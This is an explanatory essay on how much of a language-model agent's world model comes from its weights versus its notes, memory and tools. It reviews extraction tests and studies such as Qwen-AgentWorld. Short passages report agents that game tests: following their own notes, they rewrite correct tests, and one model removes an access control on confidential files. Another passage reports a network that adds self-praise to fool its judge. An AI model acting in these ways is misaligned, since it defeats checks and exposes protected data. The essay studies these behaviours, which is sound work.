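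One agent in the study, which works on simulated websites, had only the lessons. Deleting them lowered its success on all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. The drop after deletion therefore does not show that the agent relied on what the lessons contained. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have gained just from having some text there. They also found that many lessons were vague, that networks give more weight to their immediate context than to retrieved advice, and that on some tasks the knowledge in the weights was already enough.

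Agents also sometimes ignore specific facts. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memory contained the correct current value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval hardly changed this. Even with a complete and accurate transcript, an agent ignored up to half of the facts it had when a task required several.

Some notes have a strong effect, though. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that repaired ten outdated software tests and then wrote themselves a note to fix the test and not the code. Their next task was a fraud check in which the test was correct and the code had a real bug. With any of six such notes, Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the correct test. Without memory, it left the test alone in all 12 sessions. A note about deleting a temporary file also led Claude Opus 4.7 to remove an access control protecting confidential case files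 in 10 out of 10 runs. These are individual examples, not average rates.

The difference probably comes partly from the notes. An instruction to fix the test applies directly to the next decision, but a general lesson about planning carefully may not. The studies also measured different things. Zhao, Wang and colleagues mainly compared success rates, which can stay the same even when an agent takes a different route. Checking whether an agent rewrites a particular test is a much more sensitive way to detect a change in behavior.

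An edit also has to be believable. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) studied an agent that rewrites its text memory every simulated night. The researchers corrupted part of the text it was rewriting. At 40% corruption, plausible wrong details reduced recall by 17 points, while random text reduced it only slightly. After nine nights, the agent's memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted in one run with random text, but only one such note with wrong details. An agent that ignores random text may have recognised it as damage, which doesn't show that it would ignore a wrong number.

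Copies of a rule outside the weights can also interfere with the measurement. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a qualitative study that gives no rates, altered entries in an agent's working memory by hand during otherwise successful runs. When the plan was altered right after planning, the agent followed the altered version to the end. Later in a run, it often caught the change, because the conversation history still contained evidence against it. A researcher who wants to test a single rule therefore has to change it in the notes, the program and the history together.

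Even when behaviour follows the edit, the original rule may still be in the weights. Given a broken permission check, Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the bug but still rewrote the correct test, as its note instructed. The edit test shows which source the agent follows when its sources disagree, but not that the other source lacks the information.

### Ask the network to predict the next observation

A more direct approach is to leave out the memory and tools, describe a situation and an action, and prompt the network to predict what will happen. If the outcome is random, the researcher has to repeat the prompt. If the network outputs "the door opens" in 70 of 100 tries, its estimated probability for that outcome is about 0.7, with a typical sampling error of about 0.05.

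*Qwen-AgentWorld* shows how much training can improve such predictions. The Qwen team collected more than 10 million records of interaction with seven kinds of real environments: tool servers, web search, software projects, command lines, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The network first learned to continue these records, then used 7,094 selected examples to learn to reason before predicting. Finally, it made predictions for 92,308 more cases, and reinforcement learning rewarded the predictions that a language-model judge and some automatic checks rated highly.

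The team tested the networks on 2,170 steps from the runs of five strong agents, comparing each prediction with what the real environment had returned. A judge scored the predictions for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, and the team converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the smaller network's score from 47.73 to 56.39 and the larger one's from 54.74 to 58.71. GPT-5.4 scored 58.25 without this training, so ordinary training can give a strong network much of the same knowledge.

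These scores are not percentages of correct predictions, and they don't give the error bound ε in the definition of a world model. The judge requires an exact match for things the network can work out, such as the result of a calculation, but only a plausible answer for details such as which version of a program is on the machine. The score therefore mostly measures knowledge of how such systems behave in general. No network did well at predicting search results, which depend on particular facts. The best score there was 37.82, compared with 68.49 for software projects.

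The team then tested whether learning to predict makes a network a better agent. They trained a 35-billion-parameter network using only the reinforcement learning stage, in which it predicted single observations and never called a tool. They then ran it as an agent with no further training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
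| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital tasks) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital tasks) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (choosing and calling functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The training included no material of the last three kinds. On Terminal-Bench, the team also checked the network's explicit predictions, in its reasoning, of what would happen next. Of these, 69.9% were right before training and 78.3% afterwards. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before training, the network predicted that the server chose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the routing until time ran out. After training, it predicted that the check came first and fixed the list of recipients.

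This is good evidence that weights can hold a predictive model of how common software responds to actions, and that agents can use it. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better prediction. The network also received extra reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't include a network that received the same amount of training on something else. The two percentages may also come from different turns, since each network chose when to predict.

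In another experiment, the team trained a network to predict only command lines, and its scores for software projects, search and tool servers rose by 5.0 to 11.8 points. *Qwen-AgentWorld* takes this as evidence of general knowledge about environments. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of them may reflect learning what the judge scores highly. The team had to prevent that elsewhere, after the network began adding praise for its own predictions to the text the judge read.

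Prediction tests also need strict control of the input. The Qwen networks received the interaction so far and sometimes a description of the starting state, so their predictions drew on both weights and context. The same was true of the forecasts from the frozen network that Lin and colleagues used. A network may also predict well when asked but not use the prediction when it acts, or it may act on a regularity that it describes badly.

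### Probe the activations

A researcher with access to the network's activations can look for the world model in them by giving the network states and actions, recording the activations, and training a simple probe to predict the next state or its probability from them.

The conditions Li and colleagues set for such findings apply here too. They report no experiment of their own but cite a 2022 study that trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and recovered the state of the board from its activations. That is a representation of the present state, whereas to test for a transition function, a probe would have to recover the effects of moves nobody has made.

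For a scaffolded agent, the researcher should run the probe with and without the notes. If the probe recovers the patrol's speed only when the notes are in the context, the speed came from the notes rather than the weights.

A probe may also learn the transition probabilities from its training data instead of reading them from the activations. The 20-state environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and a linear probe reading 4,000 activation values has enough free parameters to fit almost any 2,000 numbers. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on transitions that were left out of its training. If the probabilities were generated at random, the held-out ones can't be predicted from the rest, so success on them would show that the activations carried the information.

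In the causal check, researchers change the representation and see whether the agent behaves as if the world had changed. A subtler difficulty is that this risks circular reasoning. Richens and colleagues point out that expecting sensible behaviour after such a change comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model of the world, which is what the check is meant to prove.

### Dividing the credit

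The results of removal and swap tests often go into a two-by-two table of networks and memory. The success rates below are invented.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Strong network | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Memory adds 0.20 for the weak network and 0.70 for the strong one. Replacing the weak network with the strong one adds 0.10 without memory and 0.60 with it. Making both changes adds 0.80, which is 0.50 more than the sum of their separate gains, 0.20 and 0.10.

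The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide such a total. It averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could join. With two parts, there are two orders:

credit to memory = ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.45

credit to the stronger network = ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.35

The two credits add up to 0.80. The method credits each part with what it adds alone, plus half of the remaining 0.50, which is the joint gain. The equal split is a convention, since the four measurements don't show that half of the joint gain belongs to memory.

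The choice of starting point also affects the result. Suppose we compare the strong network with no network, and assume that memory without a network achieves nothing. The network's credit is then the average of 0.20 and 0.90, or 0.55, and memory's is the average of 0 and 0.70, or 0.35. More of the same strong agent's performance now seems to come from its network than from its memory.

Neither calculation measures what the weights contain. The first compares two networks, so it leaves out any knowledge they share. Xu and colleagues' MemLens system uses similar credits to decide which memories to keep. An agreed rule is enough for that purpose, because the credits don't need to show where the knowledge is.

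### Success rate and the error of the recovered model

Success depends on much more than an agent's knowledge of its environment. The agent also has to plan, write working code and avoid careless mistakes, and it may succeed without needing most of what it knows.

Success rates also distort the size of differences in knowledge. Suppose a task requires ten correct predictions in a row and nothing else. An agent that gets each prediction right with probability q succeeds with probability q¹⁰, so the invented success rates correspond to the following accuracies.

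| System | Success rate | Accuracy per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network alone | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Strong network alone | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Weak network with memory | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Strong network with memory | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Memory raises the strong network's success rate 3.5 times as much as the weak network's. It raises accuracy by 0.14 for the strong network and 0.09 for the weak one, a ratio of only about 1.5. Much of the apparent interaction between network and memory comes from the length of the task.

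The error of the extracted transition function, the average of |P̂ − P|, is a better outcome for this purpose because it measures the world model directly, doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of tasks, and can be broken down by transition. For example, a researcher can edit one line in the notes and check whether only the matching probability changes.

Extraction can still miss knowledge if the agent can't work out which of two bets is more likely to win. A simple control is to state the true probabilities in the prompt and then run extraction. Any error then comes from how the agent bets.

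### An extraction experiment with removable parts

The full experiment would begin after the network's weights were frozen. A researcher would generate a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used, and give the states and actions meaningless names. By the information accounting given earlier, the weights can't contain this environment's particular probabilities. The agent would receive a record of random behaviour in the environment and could write any notes and programs.

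The researcher would then save the files, restore them before every question, and run extraction under several conditions.

| Condition | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Complete agent | The error to compare the others with |
| Notes removed | Whether the programs and weights can replace the notes |
| Programs removed | Whether the network can apply the notes by itself |
| All files and the record removed | What the network alone can supply |
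| One probability changed in every file | Whether the recovered value for that transition follows the edit |
| Same files, different network | Whether the files work without the original weights |

In a random environment, the network alone should do no better than a guess that uses no information about the environment. If it does better, information has leaked, perhaps through the wording of the questions. To measure the general knowledge in the weights, the researcher would repeat the experiment in a new environment with familiar rules, where keys open doors and boxes stop at walls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an uninformed guess has an average error of 0.25 in both environments. If the network alone has an error of 0.25 in the random one and 0.10 in the familiar one, its weights account for the improvement of 0.15.

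The weights could also help the agent learn faster from the record. After ten tries at a door that opens 70% of the time, an estimate from counting alone is typically off by about 0.14. If a network's estimates are regularly closer than that over many such doors, the network is adding something it learned in training.

With 10 trials per bet, each condition needs up to 8,000 questions, so six conditions need up to 48,000. Language models choose with some randomness, and asking each question ten times to account for this would raise the total to as many as 480,000. Testing a random sample of 200 transitions instead of all 2,000 would bring that back down to 48,000.

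Richens and colleagues ran the extraction procedure on small agents that stored an explicit model, but they did not remove or swap any parts. None of the other studies described here runs it on a language-model agent. Zhao, Wang and colleagues changed agents' memories but measured task performance, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* measured predictions without varying the memory. A pilot with ten transitions, six conditions and ten repeats would need at most 2,400 questions and could show whether language models place these bets consistently enough for the larger experiment to work.

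## What can be concluded about the network itself?

Until someone runs that extraction experiment on a language-model agent, people will draw conclusions about networks from weaker evidence. Some infer that a language model contains a world model because an agent built on it succeeds, while others infer that a network contains none because it fails without tools or memory. Each inference is missing a premise that researchers could often check.

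### Claims that cite the theorem

Suwandi, in *No World Model, No General AI*, a blog post about the theorem, concludes that there is no "model-free shortcut" to general agents. In his announcement of the post, reproduced in *Deepmind 'General agents need world models' paper*, he offers the theorem as support for a prediction by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that large neural networks learn world models through text. Suwandi states the theorem's conclusion about agents fairly, but Sutskever's prediction is about networks, and a conclusion about an agent applies to its network only when the network is the whole agent.

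Some researchers have proposed that implicit world models explain why large networks can do things nobody trained them to do. Richens and colleagues say their result supports this proposal by showing how such models could emerge. To keep its regret low across many training tasks, an agent has to learn a world model, which then helps it with tasks outside its training.

This argument is stronger than Suwandi's because what a network learns in ordinary training is stored in its weights. But it assumes that the network does the training tasks without tools or external memory. A network that always has search and a file system during training can lower its regret by learning when to search and what to save, and may still predict its environment poorly.

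*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem to say that any sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model, but it also says that the language environments where agents work "still lack a general-purpose world model". Both statements could be true if current agents aren't general enough for the theorem to apply, or if the second statement refers to a separate simulator that predicts whole observations. The paper's results fit the simulator reading better, since GPT-5.4, without the special training, predicted observations almost as well as the Qwen team's larger network.

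### "The agent succeeds, so the language model has a world model"

With its premises written out, this inference has four steps.

1. The agent meets the regret bound on the either-or goals for its environment.
2. The policy of any such agent determines a model of that environment.
3. Nothing in the scaffold supplies information about the environment.
4. So the network's weights determine the model.

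Step 2 is the theorem. Good results on a benchmark don't establish step 1, and they say nothing about step 3.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to step 1. They prove that for a non-optimal agent whose choice depends only on the present state and the goal, no failure rate below 1 holds at every goal depth. A small shortfall can compound. For example, an agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of 100 independent sub-goals has only about 37% of the best chance of achieving them all. They add that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the environment that don't matter to the task. For instance, an agent can buy things from an online shop without knowing what most of the shop's buttons do.

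Their proof makes it unrealistic to expect one failure rate to hold for ever longer goals, and so to expect an ever more accurate model from an imperfect agent. It doesn't refute the theorem, which needs the bound only up to some fixed depth, and it doesn't directly cover an agent with notes, whose choices depend on more than the present state.

Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time. For transitions that pass, they prove that the error is at most

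1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where n is the number of trials and δ, the failure rate on goals about that transition, is below one half. For a door that opens 30% of the time, with 50 trials and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.04, compared with 0.07 from Theorem 1 at the depth that 50 trials require. The part that depends on δ doesn't shrink with more trials, so Theorem 1 eventually gives the tighter bound. A researcher can use this result to claim that an agent has an accurate model of the checkout page without claiming anything about the rest of the shop.

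Step 1 is also harder to satisfy when the agent sees only part of its environment, as most language-model agents do. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can then produce identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Low regret on those goals therefore does not determine the transition function without further assumptions.

To check step 3, the researcher has to examine the whole scaffold: the prompt, the notes, any tool that can reach the environment, and whatever the agent did before it committed itself. A calculator is harmless because it contains no facts about the environment, but a search engine may contain some.

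Suppose a network starts with an empty folder and a fresh context, and its only tool is a calculator. A researcher offers it bets on what commands will do on an ordinary Linux machine, such as whether creating a folder that already exists will produce an error. The network can't run any commands before betting. If it meets the regret bound on a full set of such goals, steps 1 and 3 hold, and the model of those commands was in its weights.

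### "The bare network fails, so it has none"

The theorem implies that if an agent is competent at the either-or goals, its policy determines an accurate model. Failure at those goals doesn't show that a network lacks such a model, because the network may plan badly with a good model or be working under a handicap, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in the harness that discarded its reasoning.

In the control described in the previous section, the prompt includes the true probabilities. If the network bets well there but badly when the prompt omits them, poor betting skill can't explain the failure. The network then either lacks the probabilities or can't retrieve them for this purpose.

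A researcher who already knows that the network has no information about the environment can predict its failure. If the game is picked after the weights are frozen, a network without notes must make the same bet in the game where the door opens 20% of the time as in the one where it opens 70% of the time. A bet on at most 4 openings in 10 trials has a 97% chance of winning in the first game and a 5% chance in the second. Whichever way the network bets, it therefore fails at least 95% of the time in one of the games.

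*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes whether language models have world models as contested. It cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that networks which predict text one token at a time lack them in principle. The theorem doesn't contradict him. If he means a predictive model in the sense used here, his view and the theorem together imply that no such network could meet the bound on long goals by itself, a prediction researchers can test.

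There is some evidence against the claim that such networks can't have world models even in principle. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained on enough examples of how text environments respond can keep track of the state over long interactions, and that agents learn more efficiently with help from these models. The gains depended on how well the training covered the situations that arose. The results don't show whether an ordinary language model, without this training, has a world model.

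*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) argues that a language model is static, and that anything that changes in an agent comes from the text added to its prompt. This is a good reason to doubt that the weights track a patrol's current position, but a weaker reason to doubt that they hold the rule for how patrols move. The transition function in the theorem is also static, so fixed weights could encode it.

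Poor answers are also hard to interpret. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) asked language models to estimate the mechanical advantage of pulley systems, which is how much each system multiplies a pulling force. When the analysis controlled for features such as the number of pulleys, the true advantage had a significant positive effect on only one model's estimates. The paper concludes that it is difficult to be certain from outputs alone whether a network reasons over a model of the world. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models fail at tracking states and planning because they lack world models, but concedes that its single simplified environment can't establish this in general.

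### Which conclusions follow

In the table, "competent" means meeting the regret bound on the either-or goals, for the whole system unless the row mentions the bare network.

| What the researcher knows | What follows about the network | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did well on a benchmark, and nobody examined the scaffold | Very little, beyond an ability to work with that scaffold | That the network has a world model |
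| The agent is competent, and the scaffold supplied no facts and allowed no trials before it committed itself | The network held a model of this environment | That it uses the model to plan, or holds models of other environments |
| The agent is competent only with notes that the network wrote from its own experience | The network can infer, record and use such a model | That it held the model before play, or still would without the notes |
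| The agent is competent only with rules that developers wrote | The network can read and apply the rules | That it discovered them, since the credit for the rules is the developers' |
| The agent is competent only with a page that it found by searching | The network can find and apply what someone else wrote | That it knew the facts or could have worked them out |
| The bare network is not competent | It can't do these tasks by itself under these conditions | That its weights contain no model |
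| The weights were frozen before someone generated the environment at random | The weights hold none of its particular probabilities | That the network can't learn them from a record |
| Two agents share a network but have different notes | It contributes the same weights to both | That the two agents have the same world model |

Real agents often don't fit a single row of the table. In the board-game study by Lehrach and colleagues, for example, people supplied the rules and the network turned them into code.

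### Holding a model and being able to build one

The difference between holding a model and building one can be defined by the error of the extracted model. Let err(W, r, E) be the extracted model's average error when the weights are W and the agent's only other information about environment E is a record r of experience there. A network holds a model of E if err(W, ∅, E) is small, where ∅ is an empty record. A network can build models for a class of environments if err(W, r_E, E) is small for nearly every E in the class, where r_E is a record of reasonable length from E.

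A network holds a world model of a particular environment, whereas the ability to build world models applies to a whole class of environments. A network could have memorised the rules of backgammon but be very bad at inferring the rules of an invented game. It could also be very good at inferring rules without holding a model of a game that hasn't been invented yet.

The LessWrong post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum from lookup tables, whose entire policy is fixed before use, to idealised agents that keep modelling their situation and adjusting their policy to it. It places advanced language models between lookup tables and humans, because they can improve at some problems after deployment by learning from their context. External memory moves an agent closer to the idealised end, since the improvement can outlast the session.

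Success in one environment is weak evidence of an ability to build models of others. Theorem 1 concerns new goals in a single fixed environment. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge, including which variables influence which.

Competence across many environments is better evidence. Suppose developers froze the weights before anyone chose the environments, and the agent does well in environments that require different actions in the same situation. Yamin and colleagues' result then implies that the agent's memory distinguishes those environments, so the system can at least acquire what it needs to act.

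In the 20-state environment used by Richens and colleagues, a short program can build a model from a long record by counting how often each action led to each state. Any network that can write such a program and bet according to its output passes the test. Success is more informative about the network when the record is short and the network has to infer what the record leaves out, for instance by guessing that a box stops at walls rather than at column 7.

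Inferring, recording and using a world model are also separate abilities. Some of the agents described earlier had useful notes that they never opened, and others read the right value but didn't act on it. An agent that fails with its own notes may be good at working out rules but bad at writing them down. Giving it well-written notes from the same experience would help to show whether that is the problem.

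### Looking for the model in activations and files

A world model found in a network's activations may come from the prompt rather than the weights. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the prompt described random walks among fruits arranged on a map. By the paper's definition, a language model has a world model if a linear probe can recover this map from its activations, but the information about this particular map came from the prompt. The paper notes that its definition is narrower than those that include change over time or causes.

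*From Tokens to States* (2026) locates the world models of language models in the activations and "not in the tokens". Its main evidence is the network trained on Othello moves, whose activations encode the board with more than 99% accuracy. That network learned in training how moves change the board, but the position at any given moment also depends on the moves in the prompt. A probe that recovers the position is therefore detecting something that the weights and context produce together.

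The opposite mistake is to find no world model in the network and conclude that the agent has none, when a program such as patrol_solver.py may contain one. The researcher would have to read the program to find out.

Reading an agent's files also has limits, because the files may not be what drives its behaviour. Upreti and colleagues count a record as part of an agent's world model when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions, and they value written models because developers can inspect them. But an agent may never use a record that it could use, as the memory-edit tests showed. A file can also leave out assumptions that the network supplies from its weights. An inspector who reads "patrols move two cells" doesn't learn what the agent expects a patrol to do at a wall. Asking the agent to predict cases that the file doesn't cover can reveal some of these assumptions.

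### Checking an agent's plans against an extracted model

Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting world models from agents could make agents safer. Several safety proposals require an accurate model of the environment, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. People may be unable to build such a model for a complicated environment, even when an agent trained without an explicit model becomes competent there. In that case, the theorem guarantees that an overseer could extract a model from the agent. The guarantee improves as the agent gets better at long goals. Richens and colleagues also expect long goals to be where dangers such as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by unintended means, matter most.

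For a scaffolded agent, though, the extracted model reflects the weights, memory and tools at the time of extraction. Suppose an overseer extracts a model on Monday that gives the wrong probability of a door opening. On Tuesday the agent tries the door several times and corrects its notes. The overseer is now checking plans against a worse model than the agent's, which is the gap the proposal aims to close.

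A faulty edit could also make the notes worse. If it changes the first door's entry to 0.2, Monday's model still describes the door correctly but no longer matches what the agent expects. A plan that needs the door to open at least once in two tries has a 91% chance of success according to Monday's model but 36% according to the agent's notes, so the agent may drop a plan that the overseer expects it to follow.

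Repeating the extraction after every change to the notes would be slow, since even the 20-state environment can take up to 8,000 questions. An overseer could ask again only about the transitions that an edit seems to affect, but these are hard to identify when the notes are in ordinary English. When the agent keeps its model as a program, running the program takes much less work, but the overseer also needs to confirm that the agent plans with it.

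The theorem's guarantee is also weakest for rare transitions, which may include the accidents that a safety check is supposed to catch. Lu and colleagues' method lets an overseer concentrate on a few critical steps, such as submitting a payment form. But their procedure for certifying a transition checks the agent's choices against the transition's true probability, which must be supplied. It can therefore confirm that an agent understands a step that people already understand, but it is less useful for the environments Richens and colleagues have in mind, which people can't model.

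### Same weights, different agents

Two agents built on the same network can have different world models, so there is no single answer to whether a language model "has a world model" of a company's software. Two offices might use the same network for a year, each with its own notes. One agent could then predict the behavior of its office's billing system accurately, while the other has no information about that system. Auditing one agent would reveal little about the other beyond the general knowledge in their shared weights, and isolating that knowledge would require tests with the notes removed.

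Published scores also depend on the scaffold, and Starace calls results from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional estimates". He notes that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its figures as lower bounds because better scaffolds might raise them. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. A score is a reasonable lower bound on what a network can do with some scaffold, but not on the knowledge stored in the network, because the scaffold may have supplied that knowledge, as when a model copied published solutions from GitHub.

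A claim that one network outperforms another may hold across scaffolds even when neither network's score does. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which absolute scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed but the ranking of agents stayed stable. Starace also cites a study by Gringras, which found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety scores when the test format stayed the same.

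Claims about what networks can't do also go out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit Starace also describes, examined 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper's results were 10.85 points behind the best systems of the time on a general capability index. A paper that finds no sign of a world model may therefore have tested a network that newer ones have already surpassed, in an untuned scaffold.

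A useful report of an agent's score would name the network and its reasoning effort, and list the tools and the initial contents of memory. It would also state who or what wrote those contents and whether the agent kept its notes between tasks. A reader could then work out which row of the table applies, rather than being limited to the first row by having only the network's name and a percentage.
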